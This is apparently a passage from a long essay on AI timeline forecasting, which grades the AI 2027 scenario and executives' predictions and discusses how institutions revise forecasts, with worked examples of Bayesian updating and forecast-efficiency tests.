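*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%, or 16 months for each year.

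The result depends on how they average. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider that a worse measure. The items varied a good deal:

- SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than in the scenario, as commenters had noticed in summer 2025.
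- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had published, which contained an error.

A forecaster who graded progress against the published curve in 2025 would therefore have found much worse news than the group's own model implied. This probably affected the comparison with GPT-5 that impressed some readers that summer.

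The writers graded their own predictions and had chosen what to predict, but they published every item, and the overall grade was unfavorable. They had also expected events to fall somewhat behind the scenario, since their median dates were later. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would move its final stretch, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

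The lag has since shrunk in some areas. In February, the scenario was marked down because AI was speeding up AI research less than it had predicted, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic found a larger speed-up than METR had thought. The scenario's revenue forecast is now too low. Todd notes that it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam finds that task lengths on real research inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implies.

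### Executives' missed dates

Company executives have a poor record on dates within a year. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* is a running list of prominent predictions, and by September 2026 five had come due. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success, a prediction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures came from executives:

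- Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Altman thought AI agents might join the workforce in 2025.
- Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The fourth was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew instead.

A score of one in five is too harsh on the executives. The site looks for the loudest predictions, which are more likely to fail than careful ones. It also treats Altman's "might" as a firm prediction, and it marks a forecast as a failure whether it comes true a year late or never. Todd, who takes lateness into account, suggests that when executives said something would happen within six months, a listener should have allowed six to eighteen. By his estimate, the wait was at most three times as long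 as they said. The researchers waited about a seventeenth as long as they had expected for a major mathematical result.

### Small effects on jobs and growth

AI has changed the economy much less than one might expect from its test scores. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

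The small economic effects so far do not count against most forecasters, who had expected no large effects on growth or jobs by now. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The small effects are better evidence against inferring economic change directly from capability. They can also be used to defend a late AGI date, because if AGI means replacing people in actual jobs, three years with almost no replacement is a reason for caution.

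How strong a reason this is depends on timing. Yotzov and colleagues published in February 2026, so the three years they covered had mostly passed before coding agents could finish large jobs. Executives who regularly used AI did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. But customers paid AI companies nearly five times as much at the end of 2025 as a year before. Epoch AI considers this growth a possible exception to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

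### Did the groups that revised most do better?

Little evidence suggests that large revisions in 2023 led to good forecasts. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey cut their estimate of the remaining time to HLMI by about a third that year, yet by December 2024 they expected a famous mathematical problem to be solved a few years later than they had before. They had brought their HLMI date forward without expecting faster progress in mathematics, one of the fields where AI was about to advance fastest. Metaculus forecasters had revised by much more, but the forecasts of the few who answered the Millennium Prize question were still off by years in June 2026.

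A group's accuracy seems to depend more on how early its dates were than on how far it had moved them. Superforecasters had later dates than AI experts in 2022 and did worse in Todd's review. The leaders of AI companies had the earliest dates and missed by the least. Legg had hardly changed his forecast since 2011, so nobody could have predicted his position from the size of his revisions.

Even this pattern disappears within a single group. Epoch AI divided the 421 respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. Those with shorter timelines forecast higher scores, but the two sets of forecasts were about equally accurate, and people with longer timelines did very slightly better. But nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison can't show how people who expected it in the 2060s would have done.

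A proper test would need each group to have made the same kind of short-range forecast before and after its 2023 revision. No group covered here did that, and the differences between groups could have other causes, such as how closely their members followed AI.

### Did the errors shrink?

Some individuals improved. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that, but the wider record shows no such trend. In 2023 researchers expected to wait about nine times as long for a major mathematical result as they did, and in 2024 about seventeen times as long. Forecasters underestimated revenue for both 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 Cotra, who had placed third among the 421 respondents for 2025, forecast that METR's time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated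 AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this looked much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

Repeated errors in one direction can have two causes. Forecasters may underreact, revising in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants, or progress may keep speeding up in ways nobody could have foreseen. We can tell these apart by checking whether the trend already visible at the time would have given a better forecast.

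Extending the existing trend would have predicted time horizons much better than the LEAP panel did, so the panel's miss looks like underreaction. Cotra's miss does not, because she
deliberately forecast above the long-run trend, which pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, in case the recent acceleration continued. Then Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, up from about five for the previous model, released two and a half months earlier. In mathematics there was no trend in solved problems to extend, but FrontierMath scores had reached 40% by the end of 2025, which should have led more people to revise their forecasts than it did.

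Future forecasting errors will be harder to detect because AI systems are nearing the limit of what current tests can measure. FrontierMath scores can rise only six more points. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even Cotra's old and new forecasts were hard to tell apart using the tasks METR had then. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but they also report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

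## Why do institutions revise slowly, and when is that reasonable?

Institutions can have good reasons to revise their AI timelines slowly. Evidence about AI is often hard to interpret, and an organisation that changes its plans after every model release may soon have to change them back. Slow revision is harder to defend when an institution ignores strong evidence, or uses a late date to justify postponing work that takes years. The published dates alone seldom show why an institution revised slowly.

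### The standard for a rational revision

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely it is:

p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)].

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that next year's AI models will be impressive. If they are, she will give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance. If they are not, she will give it 10%. Her probability today should then be

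0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If she gives only 30%, she can expect her forecast to rise by 12 points on average, so she should raise it now. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this argument to fear of AI. Many people became much more worried after trying GPT-4, although they could have predicted that AI would keep getting better.

The forecaster at 42% will probably raise her forecast next year, and this is reasonable because an 80% chance of rising by 8 points balances a 20% chance of falling by 32. A predictable direction is a fault only when the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, don't average to zero. FutureSearch's version of the rule, that good forecasters cannot predict which way they will move next, is therefore a little too strict.

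The same standard limits how often large revisions should happen. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double. More generally, the chance that a probability p ever rises to q is at most p/q. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. The 2023 survey moved the 50% date from 2060 to 2047. A rational forecaster who starts at 33% can have up to a two-in-three chance of reaching 50%, so the 13-year shift does not by itself show that the earlier forecast was careless.

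A forecaster can know which way their median date could move without having made a mistake. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060, and will find out tomorrow which it is. Their median is 2060, so it can only stay there or move 30 years earlier. Their mean date, 2048, has a 40% chance of moving 18 years earlier and a 60% chance of moving 12 years later, so its expected change is zero. Most institutions that give a date publish a median, so even a predictable shift in it doesn't prove that their forecasting was faulty.

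### Why a long run of earlier dates proves little

When forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, observers often tell them to jump straight to where the trend is heading. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* explains why this can be bad advice. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2035 unless progress stalls, and thinks the chance of a stall is 10% in each of the ten years before then. Their probability of AGI in 2035 starts at 0.9^10, or 35%, and rises to 0.9^5, or 59%, after five years without a stall. It went up every year, but a stall would have cut it to zero. On average, the likely small rises and the unlikely large fall cancelled out.

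Some people did expect a stall. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021, after OpenAI reported that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. The argument was that, at that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so growth would have to stop before then and AI would enter a slump unless AGI arrived first. The true doubling time was probably six to ten months, so growth could continue for much longer. Anyone who had believed the argument had reason to shorten their timeline gradually as time passed without a slump.

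Even forecasters who use all the evidence correctly can keep revising in one direction for decades if they start with the wrong idea of how the world works. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) showed this with simulated forecasters of American interest rates, who followed the rules of probability exactly but had to learn from the data whether a change in rates would fade or last. They underreacted if they started out believing that changes faded sooner than they really did, and overreacted if they started with the opposite error. After 70 years of learning they were still far from the truth, because movements from one quarter to the next reveal little about the long run.

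AI forecasters faced a similar problem after GPT-3. Two or three years of results could not show whether its abilities were a temporary burst of progress or the start of a lasting trend. It may not help forecasters much to know that their past revisions all went the same way, either. Farmer and colleagues cite a study by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma in which adding past revisions to an economic forecasting model made its predictions of new data worse.

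A long run of revisions in the same direction can also come from overreacting. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described someone who hears several people announce a change of mind and treats each announcement as new evidence, even though all of them rest on the same facts. This person should reverse some of the revisions. There was a risk of this in November 2026, when several prominent people shortened their timelines within two weeks of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

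A run of revisions in the same direction becomes suspicious when it recurs across many separate forecasts. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between one revision and the next in 50 of 51 tests. If forecasters had used all the information in their earlier forecasts, the correlation would have been zero, and about half the tests would have come out positive by chance.

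The recorded Metaculus medians show no such pattern. Six of the ten changes in the weak AGI date went in the same direction as the change before, as did four of the eight changes in the strong AGI date, excluding one period in which the date barely moved. This is a rough check, since the recorded dates are unevenly spaced and some drift towards later dates is normal for a median. But the three changes in the strong AGI date up to spring 2023 were all large moves to an earlier date, so forecasters on the site may have underreacted then and stopped doing so afterwards.

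*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises another doubt about the AI Impacts survey. Forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year, and the review leaves open whether the 2023 result reflected this habit or a response to real progress. The 2023 median was 24 years away, which is within that range. But the 2016 and 2022 medians were 45 and 38 years away, so the habit can explain the 2023 result only if researchers adopted it that year.

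### Testing the errors

Economists have developed ways to detect slow revision across many forecasts. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare a group's errors with its latest revisions:

outcome − average forecast = a + b × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + noise.

If the group has used all the news, its latest revision should not help predict its remaining error, and b is zero. A positive b means the group tends to revise in the right direction but by too little.

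The size of b has a simple interpretation if some forecasters update fully while a share s keep their old forecasts. The average then makes only 1 − s of the necessary move, leaving s of it as an error. The ratio of error to revision is b = s/(1 − s), which rearranges to

s = b/(1 + b).

Suppose a group's average forecast of a test score rises from 30 to 50, and the score turns out to be 70. The revision and the remaining error are both 20 points, so their ratio is 1, which implies that half the group did not update. This would fit a group in which half the members moved to 70 and the rest stayed at 30.

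Researchers cannot estimate a slope from one case, though. The last 20 points may have come from a discovery nobody could have foreseen, in which case every member was up to date. Researchers need many forecasts so that surprises in opposite directions cancel out.

The forecasts for famous mathematical problems show how badly a single case can mislead. In 2023, the median date given by AI Impacts' respondents was about 2050. In 2024 it was about 2054, but the first solution came in 2026. The revision moved the forecast four years later, and the solution came about 28 years before the revised date, so the ratio of remaining error to revision is −7. With that ratio, the formula gives an impossible share of 117%.

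A well-estimated slope b does not show which members of a group were slow to revise. If b is 1, half the group may have ignored the news, or every member may have moved halfway. A matched panel could separate these explanations by showing whether each person's answers change all at once or gradually. A group's average can also move too slowly when every member responds correctly to the evidence they have. Suppose each of 100 researchers has seen a different piece of evidence and gives it the right weight. None of them has moved as far as all the evidence together would justify, so their average has not either.

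Groups outside AI also revise slowly by this measure. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found pervasive signs of slow revision among professional forecasters in the United States and other countries. The evidence on individuals is mixed. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper on American and European surveys, Jeff Fuhrer found that individuals also underreact to new information. But Farmer and colleagues cite work by Bordalo and others in which individuals overreacted to news about several economic variables, while the average of their forecasts underreacted.

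It is hard to tell whether institutions revised their AI timelines too slowly, mainly because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Forecasts of test scores can be checked, and the early results fit underreaction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1% in a year. It rose to 67.5%. Forecasters were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts were further off than the forecasters. However, two contests are too few to rule out an unexpected acceleration in AI progress as the cause.

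### Testing the movement

A different test needs no outcomes, only a record of changing probabilities. It starts from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be growing more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster,

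expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p).

To see why, take one revision from p to q. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so this expression averages zero.

Suppose a forecasting team's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 0.10 to 0.40, back to 0.25 and up to 0.45. The movement is

0.30² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.1525.

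Uncertainty has risen by 0.1575, from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The team has changed its mind a good deal and become less certain, which looks like overreaction.

However, the equation holds only on average, so a single series of forecasts is weak evidence about whether a team is rational. Suppose the team's next revision is to 100%, because AGI has arrived. That adds 0.55², for a total movement of 0.455. A rational team that starts at 0.10 should average a total of 0.09, but its total can reach 0.455 or more up to one time in five. Most statisticians would want a much less probable result before calling the team irrational.

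The test is even weaker at detecting institutions that revise too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chance of winning very slightly, so if he never makes one, a rational observer's forecast moves very little in total. They show that a single series of forecasts can't prove a forecaster irrational, however little it moves, so a critic can't use the test to show that one institution revised too slowly. A large collection of forecasts could show that forecasters in general do.

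Published dates make it harder to tell whether an institution revised its timeline reasonably. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however much or little it moves, could come from a rational forecaster if nobody knows how uncertain the forecaster was. Someone who is sure AGI will arrive within two years of 2040 should rarely move the date by ten years, while someone who considers anything from 2027 to 2100 possible may have to. Most institutions that name a date don't say how uncertain they are. Their revisions would be much easier to check if they published a probability each year for the same milestone and deadline, such as HLMI by 2040.

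Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. These forecasters revised too much, while the economic averages revised too little. The difference between individuals and averages may explain part of this, and the strength of the evidence may explain more. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster could therefore revise too much from week to week and too slowly after a breakthrough.

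### Attention, noise and conservatism

The simplest cause of slow revision is that institutions rarely update their views. Textbooks are the clearest case, since a printed book cannot change between editions. Rare updating may also explain the AI Impacts survey results, even though AI Impacts asks for a new answer each time. Fewer than one respondent in twelve had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The others could easily have repeated an old opinion until ChatGPT prompted them to reconsider, which would explain why the survey results barely changed up to 2022 and then shifted a lot. Famous people in AI also rarely update their predictions. FutureSearch left most of them off its chart because they give no specific predictions or don't generally revise the ones they give.

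It is often reasonable for individuals to update their timelines rarely. A computer vision researcher loses little by holding an outdated estimate of when HLMI will arrive. This becomes a problem when governments and journalists treat the average of such estimates as the field's considered judgement.

Noisy evidence calls for small steps even from people who pay constant attention. In the standard textbook case, where both the forecaster's uncertainty and the error in the evidence follow a bell curve, the forecaster should move this fraction of the way towards what the evidence suggests:

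(own uncertainty)² ÷ [(own uncertainty)² + (error in the evidence)²].

Suppose a forecaster's date has a standard deviation of 10 years, and a new result points to an earlier date with a standard deviation of 20. She should move a fifth of the way to the earlier date, because the weight on the new result is her variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or 100 ÷ (100 + 400). Full-time forecasters did much the same when they discounted what Anthropic's staff said about their own speed, as did Todd when he forecast halfway between an old trend and a new one.

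Noise in individual reports becomes a weaker reason to revise slowly as reports accumulate. If a forecaster's own estimate has an error of 10 years, and five independent sources, each with an error of 20 years, point to the same date, she should move 56% of the way to that date. Reports from one company's employees are far from independent, so outsiders had reason to wait for METR's assessment, but less reason to leave their timelines almost unchanged until then.

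Conservatism, the habit of giving strong evidence too little weight, would explain why the researchers' HLMI date hardly moved after GPT-3 and the models of spring 2022. The LEAP panel's low forecasts of time horizons are also consistent with it. The opposite tendency, overreacting to weak evidence, would explain why the strong AGI date on Metaculus moved by seven months within 17 days in early 2026, when no single piece of news seemed to justify the change. No one has run the experiments on people forecasting AI, so these cases only resemble the experimental results.

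Carlsmith offers a related explanation. He accepted the arguments about AI risk years before they felt real to him, and he compares this to young men who know that war is terrible but learn what that means only in the trenches. On this view, people respond more to how vividly they encounter evidence than to how strong it is. This fits governments particularly well. GPT-3 surprised specialists more than ChatGPT did, but officials began to plan for near-term AI only after millions of people had talked to ChatGPT.

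### Committees, reputation and vague milestones

Committees slow revision in two ways. They take time to agree on a text, which may soon be out of date. The International AI Safety Report, for example, was finished fifteen days before OpenAI announced o3. Their rules can also let a few cautious members block a change. Suppose a panel of nine publishes a statement such as "AGI is likely by 2035" only if seven members accept it. If six members move their estimates from 2060 to 2030, the panel's published position stays the same until a seventh agrees. It then changes all at once, although the members changed their minds over several years.

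This slowness can serve a purpose. A text that thirty governments have accepted is harder to dismiss than one person's forecast, and its writers had to persuade people who disagreed with them. Bengio's personal note about o3 was a sensible way around the delay, since he did not imply that the whole group had considered the news.

Reputation gives forecasters another reason to revise slowly. Scientists wrote a public letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw her date of 2026, but nobody had written a comparable letter about her previous date of 2050. A leader who is late along with everyone else will probably escape the blame that falls on one who is early and alone. Changing a date twice is also embarrassing, as the AI Futures Project found when newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predictions. These risks would encourage institutions to wait until they could make one large, safe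 revision.

There is little evidence that fear of ridicule slows revision, because people rarely admit that they kept quiet to avoid it. Some forecasters also show that the embarrassment is bearable. In March 2026, Cotra published a correction whose title admitted that she had underestimated AI again, and she remained one of the most respected people in the field. Carlsmith recommends simply saying "oops" when an old forecast turns out to be far off.

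Vague milestones allow an institution to avoid revising at all. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute the concept of AGI, including the ideas of intelligence and generality on which it rests. A government that calls AGI "plausible in the coming years" can repeat the phrase in 2026, 2028 and 2030 without anyone knowing whether its timeline has moved. A company can also bring the date closer by choosing an easier meaning of the term, as Altman may have done in January 2025. In both cases, readers can't tell from the wording whether the institution changed its mind quickly or slowly.

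### Should plans follow the forecasts?

Kokotajlo's revisions to his AGI forecast are a good argument for not reacting to every new estimate. In 2025 he moved his date later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again, ending close to where he had started. A government that read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and then ignored the subject for nineteen months would have ended up with nearly the same date as one that followed every revision. If the government following the revisions had cut its safety budget in 2025 and restored it in 2026, it would have lost staff and time without any benefit.

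It was reasonable for Kokotajlo to revise his forecast, because a forecaster's job is to report current beliefs, and changing a number takes almost no effort. Changing an institution's plans is harder because it means moving people and money and changing laws. It can therefore be rational for an institution to revise its forecast every quarter but change its plans only when the forecast has moved a long way.

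Some scholars go further and argue that policy should not depend much on capability dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A health regulator that accepts this could move its date for AGI by a decade and barely change its forecast of when patients will benefit.

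Narayanan and Kapoor had set out an earlier version of this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. That summer, disappointment with GPT-5 moved some people towards their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that anyone who had changed their mind because of one weak model had perhaps misunderstood the argument. It is about how long people take to adopt a technology, and one model release is little evidence about that either way.

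Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They want institutions to reform and to ask, for instance, whether drug testing could be faster. They also consider society's resilience to AI risks the most neglected defence. An office that cites slow adoption as a reason to postpone reform or work on resilience is using only part of their argument.

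The main question is whether the important effects of AI have to wait for wide adoption. Hospitals and courts adopt new tools slowly, but an AI company can use its own models as soon as it finishes them, and METR found that this was probably the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress. Hackers don't need to wait for a regulator either. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. If that weakness lasts, AI companies will still depend on human researchers, which will limit how much AI can speed up their progress. Otherwise, slow adoption elsewhere will offer little protection.

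Critics of slow revision reply that preparation takes years, so institutions cannot wait until they are sure. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls for urgent work on governance and alignment, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the more useful point that low forecasts leave less time to prepare, because organisations rely on them when deciding what to deploy, and governance systems assume gradual progress.

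How much this matters depends on the lead time, meaning the years an institution needs to get ready. If F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years and the lead time is L, an institution that starts today has a chance F(L) of being too late. Waiting another year raises that chance by

F(L + 1) − F(L).

Delaying preparation by a year is worthwhile only if the saving, as a fraction of the damage from being unprepared, exceeds the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives that year. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the estimated probability of HLMI rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 10% and 50%. In the 2023 survey, it rose by about 2 points a year. A government that took either survey seriously should therefore have started any preparation for which a year's delay saved less than 1% of the possible damage. Although the median date moved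 13 years earlier between the surveys, the case for starting became only about one and a half times as strong. An institution could have kept 2060 as its median date and still prepared in time, provided that it considered the chance of earlier arrival and did not treat 2060 as a deadline.

The calculation leaves out the risk of preparing for the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was a poor fit for general-purpose models, but having a bill to amend still saved the EU time. Even so, 52 months passed between the proposal and the first duties on developers of such models.

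Very short timelines change which preparations make sense. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, a law that takes three years will probably come into force after AI has taken over AI research, and passing it a year sooner may not help. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when superintelligence comes later. By that standard, a government would keep working on the law and meanwhile rely on steps it can take within months. Britain and the United States took such steps in 2023, when they set up their AI institutes without waiting for legislation.
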